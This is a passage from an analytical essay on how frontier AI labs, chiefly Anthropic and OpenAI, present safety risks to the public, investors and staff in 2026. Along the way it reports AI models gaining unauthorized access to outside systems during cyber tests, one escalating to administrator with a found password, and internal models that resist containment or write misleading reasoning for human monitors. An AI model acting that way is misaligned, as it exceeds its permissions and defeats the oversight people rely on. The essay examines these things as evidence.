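| Embedded evaluators in every frontier lab | Each lab, with governments requiring it of the others | To do it now, whatever others do |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Labs in democracies, with government help | Nothing on its own |
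| Coordination with authoritarian states | The United States and other democratic governments | Nothing on its own |

Governments are the clearest audience for the proposals because they have a part in all three steps. According to the Chinese business commentary *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's Snap of the Fingers") (锦缎, 2026), Amodei also wants the United States to withhold advanced chips from China and stop the theft of American models. Those passages would address the objection Senator John Cornyn raised when he asked, "Will China?"

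The blank cells in the last column are easy to overinterpret, because one company can't coordinate by itself. In his note on Amodei's essay, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubted that the measures fit the danger and relayed Anthropic's earlier view of a pause by a single lab: "It would change who the front-runner is." Still, Anthropic could have promised in September to slow its own work somewhat, and it did postpone a training run in November. So the need for coordination explains why Amodei asked others to act, but doesn't fully explain why he offered no slowdown of his own.

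The terms for embedded evaluators are exact, down to a desk, a badge and a laptop, but those for the industry's speed limits are not. 锦缎 describes a system of checkpoints in which a model with ability X would need certified safety properties Y and Z, but someone still has to decide what X, Y and Z are. This difference is poor evidence of evasion, because it is roughly what one would expect from a company that controls its own building but not its rivals.

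The alarming passages also contain numbers. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even with these figures, the claim is hardly testable, because he wrote only that a swarm could be capable of this. He will not have been wrong if it hasn't happened by September 2027.

**Omissions.** The essay doesn't discuss Anthropic's commercial prospects, though it appeared just before a share listing. Amodei had a legal reason to avoid the company's finances, since Anthropic had filed its S-1 confidentially on June 1 and rules limit what companies may say before a listing. The omission may therefore be less telling than 锦缎 suggests. Elsewhere, Amodei is frank about omissions. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his remark about Anthropic's long risk reports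 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," which Amodei gives as a reason for allowing outsiders access.

In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable," because authoritarian countries would keep going. In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were too slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. By September, he also wanted AI development to slow down.

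This is a real change of position, which the essay explains by the events of the summer. Amodei had begun to change his position before September, though. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* records that he and several co-founders signed an open letter by lab employees earlier that summer, and that Anthropic endorsed it. The letter called for the means to slow down deliberately, which is weaker than calling for a slowdown, but his signature makes it unlikely that he came up with the whole idea in the week he published the essay.

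### The dispute over motives

Burke's Associated Press report links the warnings to the midterm elections and the share listings, which would explain why two fierce competitors spoke up in the same month. The evidence for this link comes mostly from outsiders interpreting the companies' behavior, not from anyone who saw the decision being made. In reply, OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models, and Anthropic to its years of asking for regulation. Anthropic's reply partly counters the theory about timing, because Amodei was asking the Senate for AI regulation in July 2023, which a listing in November 2026 can't explain. But it doesn't explain why he started asking for a slowdown when he did.

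In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Semafor's technology editor Albergotti (2026) saw a commercial calculation and suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. 锦缎 makes this case most fully. By its figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $17 billion in May, $13 billion in June and only $5 billion in July, when it reached $65 billion. Investors expected at least $100 billion by the end of the year, and at July's growth rate of about 8% a month, Anthropic would have fallen just short. On this reading, a company that could not publicly defend its numbers could present its slowdown as a choice.

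The same article later undercuts this theory by citing trackers who put July's figure above $74 billion. On that figure, revenue grew faster in July than in June, so there was no slowdown to disguise. 锦缎 also grants that Amodei's reasons for alarm are sound. In its view, there may be real danger ahead, and the leading company also wants to make its lead permanent.

Trent (2026) is less generous in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat," meaning a barrier that keeps competitors out. The rules could have that effect if they carried large fixed costs that small companies couldn't afford. However, a limit on the most capable models restricts the leader first and gives everyone behind it time to catch up. Whether pacing would protect Anthropic depends on the design of the rules, most of which Amodei had left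 open in September.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing manifestos by technology executives, is more interested in who should hold power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says. But he objects that Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public," and that every proposal happens to benefit Anthropic. He would rather have the government enforce the law and hold companies liable for harm than let the industry design its own supervision.

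Most of this argument holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere, which makes it stronger than the accusations of hype. The point about the listing is its weakest part. Someone who believed that a careful lab must stay at the front would also want the capital to stay there. Going public fits both that belief and ambition, so it is weak evidence of which one is the motive.

Other readers took the warning largely at face value. Ball calls the essay a real reversal. Six days before it appeared, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, described an agreement forming across the industry and quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki: "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace." In August, Mowshowitz had written in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the Hugging Face affair was making many people far more alarmed, and rightly so. On this reading, Amodei said in September what a growing number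 of people in his field were already saying. Altman and other rivals endorsed him within hours, though they had interests of their own.

### Coincidences and motives

Almost everyone in this dispute appeals to timing, and every theory fits some date in the summer or autumn of 2026. Reports of slower revenue came out in mid-August. On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the essay came only days after an employee resigned over safety. Anthropic's listing was expected in October, and the midterms were in November.

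A statement's publication date is useful evidence for one motive only if the other motives make that date less likely. Suppose an executive who was frightened by the incident would have had a 50% chance of publishing that September, and one who was preparing for a stock market listing would have had a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so an observer who began with even odds would end up only 55% confident that the listing was the motive. An executive could also have both motives.

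Later events are a little more helpful. If Amodei had only wanted to prepare the market, he could have dropped the subject once Anthropic went public on November 19, but eleven days later he postponed the training run. This counts against the simplest version of the listing theory, but not against a lasting wish to be known as the careful company, since that reputation would still be worth money after the sale.

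If a critic proved that Amodei wrote the essay to raise the share price, the danger from AI would be the same, but the proof would change how much an observer should learn from his warning. If he would have published it whether or not he believed it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observer should rely on the rest of the evidence, without treating the proof as a reason to think AI is safer than that evidence suggests.

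This matters more for some claims than for others. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, so readers do not need to trust Amodei about what the agents did. Outsiders depend heavily on what Anthropic chooses to report about the speed of recursive self-improvement inside the company, so a motive to exaggerate is a good reason for caution there. The forecast about the internet in 6 to 12 months is mostly Amodei's own judgment. A reader who distrusts him can reasonably set it aside, but would need other evidence to conclude that it is wrong.

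## What labs tell investors

Six weeks after Amodei's essay called for slower progress, Anthropic had to describe the dangers of AI to prospective investors in its S-1 of October 26, 2026. The filing covers much of the same ground as the essay, but the company faces stiffer penalties for getting it wrong. Comparing the two can therefore help show which public claims Anthropic was willing to defend in court. The comparison takes some care, because even in an S-1 some kinds of statement carry almost no risk of penalty.

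### How securities law shapes a prospectus

The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue the company if its registration statement misstated an important fact or left out a fact it should have included. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. An investor who felt misled by an essay on Amodei's website would generally have to prove deliberate or reckless deception.

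A company takes a large risk by leaving out a danger and almost none by including one, since nobody can collect damages over a disaster that the company warned of and that never happened. Companies going public have another reason to include many warnings. Congress protects established public companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but the protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A new issuer has to rely on judges, who are more forgiving of an optimistic forecast if specific warnings came with it. A company whose leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one whose leaders put it at 25% could therefore print much the same paragraph about it, so the paragraph is weak evidence of what either company's leaders believe.

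The length of the risk list is also a poor guide. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum's run to 50,400, and it makes quantum computers, which aren't widely seen as a catastrophic danger. Meta went public in 2012, so part of the gap between its filing and Anthropic's may be because lawyers now write more.

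Statements about what has already happened deserve more weight than warnings about what might happen. A federal appeals court has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for presenting events that had allegedly already occurred as mere possibilities, so a careful company says when an incident has taken place. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to become an administrator. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's statement that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Anthropic had no legal reason to invent such facts, which it had an obvious commercial reason to leave out.

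In its S-1, Anthropic also reassured investors that it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. If its own files contained such evidence, shareholders would have a strong legal case against it, so the S-1 is more trustworthy on this question than a press interview.

Claims about plans and products also create liability if they are false, so companies word them to promise as little as possible. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the release process in the S-1. Before every release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay, restrict or withhold the model. Anthropic would be exposed to liability if it skipped the examination, but not if it carried out the examination, found something alarming and released the model anyway.

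Anthropic has to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Readers who miss this notice might assume that a regulator has vetted the document.

Rules limit what a company may say before a listing, to stop it from stirring up demand without the warnings attached. In June, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a few sentences that it had submitted a confidential draft, and cited Rule 135, which lists the few facts such a notice may contain. In its pricing announcement of November 18, Anthropic (2026) repeated that it was making the offer only through the prospectus. Silence about revenue or future models between those dates could have been a lawyer's decision, so an observer should infer almost nothing from it.

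Statements made during such a period are also hard to interpret. In 2004 Google reprinted a *Playboy* interview with its founders in its prospectus because the magazine had published it while the restrictions applied. Amodei may have taken a small legal risk by publishing a long essay in September, which would be slight evidence of sincerity. Or his lawyers may have told him that an argument about policy was legally safe.

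### The S-1 beside the essays

The table compares what investors and the public heard on four matters.

| Matter | Investors, in the S-1 | The public, from Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns about it | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Slowing down alone | Support for industry-wide limits that could slow Anthropic's growth | The same in September, then a delay of at least six weeks in November |
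| AI that improves AI | Anthropic will lose to rivals without it | Labs must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" |
| Overruling management | Exact voting rights for trustees, founders, staff and shareholders | Outside evaluators who check and report |

In the S-1's main sentence on catastrophe, which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reprints, Anthropic writes that researchers, officials and some of its own people have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards. The sentence gives no indication of how confident any of them are. By contrast, Amodei wrote in his own voice in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. Nolan notes that the estimate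 of 10% to 25% is also Amodei's own.

Some of this difference comes from the law. A probability is an opinion, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it doesn't hold that opinion or omits facts that undercut it. A cautious lawyer would cut Amodei's number whether or not he believed it, so its absence is poor evidence that he doesn't. Still, an investor who read only the S-1 would think Anthropic is much less worried than its chief executive says he is.

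Anthropic told investors and the public nearly the same thing that autumn about slowing down alone. It told investors that it supports rules that would bind it too and could affect "how and when we develop or release new models". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company will let in embedded evaluators but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. That was also the position in the September essay. Anthropic also gave investors a business reason for wanting common rules. Ortutay quotes its warning about a serious accident with any company's frontier model, even if Anthropic's own models cause no harm.

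The position changed when Amodei postponed the training run. If Anthropic had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares, and the delay mattered to their value, it should have told the buyers. So either it made the decision in the eleven days after the listing, or it considered a six-week delay too short to matter.

The tone on money differs more. In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The draft prospectus reached the press later that month, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear and stressed its need to keep releasing models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated its willingness to pay for safety. Securities law doesn't excuse such an understatement, because it gives a company that expects to give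 up revenue for safety a strong reason to warn investors prominently, so that they have little ground to complain afterward. Anthropic did state on the cover of the S-1 that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the public's interests. It may have had no plans for larger sacrifices, but if it did, it most likely described them so mildly because it wanted a good price for its shares.

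The investor and public versions differ most on AI that improves AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which he glosses as recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. In public, Amodei doubted in September whether labs should pursue it at all, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent the full version.

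These positions are compatible if the limits bind everyone, because a lab can hold back without falling behind when its rivals must do so too. In a passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic tells investors that it wants industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development. The public caution therefore amounts to a conditional pledge, though a reader who saw only the words "if at all" could easily miss the condition. The S-1 is the better guide to what Anthropic will do if no such rules arrive, because investors could claim the company had misled them if it called a technology essential to its business while privately planning to give it up.

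The S-1 is also much more informative about who can overrule management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

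Outside shareholders have little power by comparison. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports the company's warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. Sharma adds that to enforce the trust agreement in court, shareholders must hold 10% of a defined class of votes for at least a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's valuation, that stake is probably worth tens of billions of dollars. This eases one worry about the listing, because new shareholders who want faster releases can't simply vote for them, though they can sell their shares.

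The arrangement is weaker against the founders themselves. Sharma explains that under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would create most of the danger anyway. The evaluators in Amodei's essay can inspect and report, which could embarrass management, but the trust can replace most of the board. These voting rights are better evidence than any of Amodei's essays of whether a safety promise would survive a chief executive who didn't want to keep it.

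### Why critics disagree about the S-1

Nolan, writing in *Fortune*, called the risk factors perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. They include human extinction and a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Mowshowitz thought the company played down the danger in the same document, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treating the problem of keeping models under control as routine.

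Both are right, because they make different comparisons. Nolan judged Anthropic against ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz judged it against what its own leaders say elsewhere. Nolan's comparison shows that the S-1 is unusual. Mowshowitz's is more useful for working out what Anthropic believes, because it compares what the same speaker tells different audiences.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the S-1 counts harms only where they might cost Anthropic money. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with Oxfam. By his account, the company mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills among workers who rely on it. He proposes a second document, a public risk statement, for people who bear the harms but don't own shares.

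Chakravorti has identified a real gap, but it exists mostly because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Its omissions are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't care about everyone else. Several of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, have little to do with Anthropic. His criticism is stronger because Anthropic has a legal duty to consider the public and, in his judgment, reports its efforts to do so without the results.

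Lansing points out that the S-1 may have influenced the essays. Amodei could hardly deny the dangers in public when an employee resigned over safety in September, because a draft on file already described them. This is plausible, and it means his agreement with that employee was less revealing than it looked. But the law requires companies to tell investors what matters to an investment, and Lansing overstates it in writing that they must tell the whole truth. As an example of how far this disclosure goes, Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation."

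### What other companies tell their investors

Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity. His company SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in its filing of more than 250 pages. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its warnings to investors, which implies that SpaceX did not. If so, the law doesn't require every AI company to mention extinction, and Anthropic had some choice about including it. That makes its warning slightly better evidence of concern than boilerplate would be. But the two companies are in different positions. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, while Anthropic sells little besides AI, and its staff had voiced their fears so publicly that leaving them out would have been risky.

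Google and Meta are already public, so their investors get annual reports. Since early 2019, Google's parent, Alphabet, has used its reports to warn that AI products can raise ethical and legal challenges that might damage its brands. Meta has cautioned in recent reports that AI carries significant risks and may not benefit the business. These warnings concern a product line at companies that make most of their money from advertising. They may become less suitable as the companies put more money into AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

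OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its listing in 2027, so outsiders can't yet compare the prospectus with Altman's speeches. OpenAI's older operating agreement gives some indication of how the company addresses investors. In it, OpenAI told investors in its for-profit arm to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know what role money would play once machines matched human abilities. Read literally, this discourages investment, but it also tells prospective investors that OpenAI expects to build something powerful enough to make money obsolete.

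### Whether danger sells

Many critics suspect that labs deliberately use safety warnings to attract investors. If Amodei warns that AI agents could soon take over the internet, he implies that companies like his can build such agents, and investors pay for that capability. A warning could therefore raise a company's value even though it sounds like a reason not to invest.

If Anthropic had used warnings of danger to attract investors, those warnings should have been strongest where investors were paying most attention, but the company toned them down for that audience. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei promising prospective buyers in a video "an age of miracles" if the company does things right, and adding that it must manage the risks carefully. Securities law can't explain the restraint, since it sets no upper limit on warnings.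 A subtler version of the theory is still possible, that the essays had already advertised the danger and Anthropic only needed the S-1 to sound respectable.

The success of the sale shows that the warnings didn't scare buyers off, but not that they attracted any. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale beat the record of SpaceX, which had raised $75 billion with less than half as many pages of risk factors. Buyers also had ordinary reasons to buy. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which he considered disappointing.

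Researchers could test the theory more directly by giving professional investors two versions of a prospectus with the same revenue and test results, one with the passages on catastrophe and one without, and asking what they would pay. If the theory is right, investors should offer more for the version with the warnings. Before the listing, people were betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets, which fell about 4% on the third-quarter revenue figures. Researchers could also check how those markets moved when Amodei published his September essay, but the result would be hard to interpret because he warned of danger and called for a slowdown on the same day.

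The most direct evidence that a company uses warnings to attract investors would be internal messages in which executives chose a warning for its effect on the share price. Without such messages, an observer can look at which dangers the company volunteers. A company using warnings this way would stress flattering dangers, such as models too clever to contain, and say little about embarrassing ones. Anthropic discloses both kinds in its S-1. Mills notes that it also admits to having underestimated how much computing power it would need, and to commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars that it must honor even if customers leave. But the law requires companies to disclose problems like these, so essays and interviews, where executives choose their own subjects, are a better place to look for a bias toward flattering dangers.

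## What labs tell employees and recruits

Lab employees are the people most likely to have seen such internal messages. They also run the safety tests, read the incident reports and notice when a release date changes, so they can check statements that investors have to take on trust.

Employees can also punish a false statement by leaving, often for a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The episode is only partly reassuring, because the staff used their power against the board that was supposed to oversee the company, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that his removal had put at risk. Employees restrain a lab on safety only if enough of them care more about safety than about what the lab pays them.

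### How a promise to recruits becomes expensive to break

Recruits know much less about a lab than its employees do. They choose a lab mostly on its reputation, so it can attract them with promises that don't bind it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team and invited researchers to apply in the same announcement. Applicants could find out whether the team would get that computing power only after they were hired.

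A lab that recruits on a safety promise gathers the people most likely to notice and resent a broken one. In an invented example, two labs each employ 1,000 researchers, and replacing a researcher costs $5 million. At the first lab, 300 joined because of a safety promise, and a third of them would quit if management broke it, which would cost the lab $500 million. At the second, only 30 joined for that reason, so losing a third of them would cost $50 million. The promise is therefore more credible from the first lab, even if its managers are just as cynical as the second lab's.

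This protection weakens after the first broken promise. The 100 people who minded most are gone, and their replacements joined knowing what had happened, so breaking the next promise will probably hurt the lab less.

### The reason recruits give

When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei has them tell the companies they turned down why, hoping those companies will copy the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect because nobody coordinates it, and he reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

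A company that has lost a candidate has good reason to listen when told why, since most candidates give only a polite explanation. But Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic must show they fit its culture, so they may cite X whether or not they care about it. That gives the company they turned down a false impression of how much X matters to recruiting.

The error could be large. Suppose X was the deciding reason for 10 recruits out of 100, and half of the other 90 mentioned it in interviews because it seemed the right thing to say. If all 55 later repeat it to the rival, the rival will overestimate X's importance more than fivefold. Amodei makes his request after the candidate has accepted, when the pressure to impress is lower. But he makes it to people who have already given X as their reason, and few would want to take that back in front of their new chief executive.

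Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. If a rival lets in outside testers because it wrongly believes this will attract recruits, the testers still get access, though the rival might withdraw it after noticing that recruits don't care.

A better test of what recruits care about is whether they will give up money for it. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired people through online marketplaces and found that those randomly chosen to be told about the employer's social responsibility asked for less pay. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real company and found that advertising its work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% raise would have.

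These results support Amodei's claim that good practices attract people. They also show why an uncommitted lab would want to fake those practices, because the workers responded to a description they could hardly check. It is uncertain how far the results apply to AI researchers, who earn much more and can ask friends inside a lab what it is like.

### The open letter of July 2026

Employees also make their own statements. On July 28, 2026, staff of several frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures that day. It later had 1,171. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

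Signing the letter was probably safe for most of the employees who signed. The LessWrong user DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed and that OpenAI's X account had shared the letter. DW11 saw no chief executives on the list at first, so Amodei probably added his name later, but several of Anthropic's co-founders were already on it. A junior employee could have signed out of conviction or to agree with the boss, so any one signature is weak evidence of conviction.

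The number of signatures is more useful, because it shows that a modest version of the worry was respectable inside the labs by midsummer. OpenAI alone accounted for 394 signatures. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge". An employee who had worried privately could now see that a thousand others had signed their names to the same worry, which makes it less lonely to complain or leave.

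Amodei may have written his September essay partly for staff. He called it *We Must Pace the Frontier* about six weeks after more than a thousand employees had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. That title would have suited an executive who wanted to show his own researchers that he had heard them. But he had signed the letter himself, and may simply have used what had become the ordinary name for the idea.

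### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Neither company commented immediately.

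Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares there only begin to vest, or become theirs outright, after six. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes his account of leaving without any. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic went public. Someone who only wanted to talk up the company's value would have stayed until then.

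Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believed his warning. It doesn't fully rule out a financial motive, because he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and those shares could gain value from talk of how powerful AI is becoming. But they could also lose a lot of value if governments acted on his call for a pause, so they don't explain his actions well.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a lab under pressure to race has "to cut corners". His resignation therefore reflects an informed person's forecast rather than an accusation that Anthropic had broken a promise, and it is little evidence of whether the company had kept its word up to then.

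One employee's public resignation over safety also can't show that his colleagues agreed with him. If a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a one-in-2,000 chance of quitting publicly over safety in any year, however safe the company is, the chance of at least one such resignation that year is about 92%. An observer learns more from a rising number of departures, or from what the people who left had seen and what they gave up by leaving.

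Coxon claimed that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed, even though they agreed about the danger, so we can't assume that employees who stay are confident in the company.

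### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI replied on October 9 that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

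*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, while the researchers gave several.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He was told, verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
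- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She answers that the company gave her access for recruiting and that she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He says senior people knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

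Wang's account would be the easiest to check. Both sides seem to agree that she had the access, and OpenAI's own records should show whether she asked for it to be removed. Korbak's case is less clear because, according to Korbak and colleagues, the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Balesni's charge concerns a motive, which only internal documents could establish.

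Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which looks suspicious but doesn't show why they were dismissed. People who discuss a sensitive incident with outsiders would be the first target of a company that wanted less scrutiny, but they also have more chances than most to break rules about information. OpenAI's refusal to give details is also ambiguous, because employers often keep quiet about dismissals whether or not they were fair. How OpenAI treats evaluators afterwards should be more informative. The three feared that it would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors can see.

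The firings also sent a message to the remaining staff, whether or not OpenAI intended it. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what is safe to do themselves. The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Such rules would help even if the dismissals were justified.

Outsiders should now be less reassured by silence from OpenAI's staff. Suppose that before October, someone would have spoken out 60% of the time if something was badly wrong, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. Silence would then have halved the odds of serious trouble. If fear has lowered those chances to 20% and 4%, silence cuts the odds by only about a sixth. A complaint is now stronger evidence than before, with a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 3, because fewer people will risk speaking out over something minor.

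### Secrecy, shares and the law

Contracts affect what employees can say in public. Confidentiality terms usually let former employees give opinions but not technical details, so the author of a vague resignation post may have no specific evidence or may not be free to share it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after reporters exposed them, but the silence of people who left before then is almost useless as evidence.

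Employees who leave before their shares vest lose them, which keeps some worried people in their jobs and makes an early exit like Coxon's stronger evidence of real concern. Once employees own shares they can sell, they give up less by leaving, so resigning is weaker evidence. Those who still hold shares have a financial reason not to frighten investors. Anthropic's listing will probably have both effects on its staff, so the same resignation would be weaker evidence in 2028 than it was in September 2026.

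Whistleblower law mostly protects people who go to the authorities. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who work on serious safety risks at frontier developers from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to employees who post on X, talk to a reporter or, apparently, talk to a private evaluator such as METR. Speaking publicly is therefore riskier than filing a report, and several employees may have reported a lab confidentially even if none has criticized it in public.

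Securities law gives employees another way to report false safety claims. When a tip leads to a large fine, the SEC pays the person who sent it between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting the SEC. An Anthropic employee who knew that a safety claim in the S-1 was false could report it and perhaps receive a large award. That makes the S-1 more believable, but a tip could also come from someone with no interest in safety.

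Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that in October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to continue the training pause until independent oversight existed. Their letter doesn't bind the company, but employees can infer from it that some members of Congress would listen to them.

### Doubts about unreleased models

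In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her about models that are hard or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives were out of touch with the danger.

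Two dozen sources are much better than one, and they took some risk by talking to a reporter less than two months after OpenAI's dismissals. But they are anonymous, so readers can't tell how senior they are or what shares they own, and not all of them worked at the two companies. "Many" could also mean a small proportion of employees. If the companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% held this view, that would be 100 people, more than enough to supply two dozen sources.

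Anonymous insiders can also be boasting, since calling their own product "too powerful to release" flatters it. But boasting doesn't explain well why these sources complain that executives might choose profits over safety, or why they describe models deceiving the people who monitor them, a trait few customers would find attractive.

Neither company denied the report in its reply to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us," which does not commit the company to doing either.

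According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Restricting models to internal use would also make employees more important as witnesses. Thousands of outsiders probe every public model and publish what they find, but only a lab's staff and any evaluators it lets in could say whether its claims about an internal model were true.

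## What labs tell governments

A government could demand access to internal models, which outside evaluators now get only by invitation, and could keep a dangerous model off the market. When labs talk to officials about safety, they are usually trying to influence how officials use these powers.

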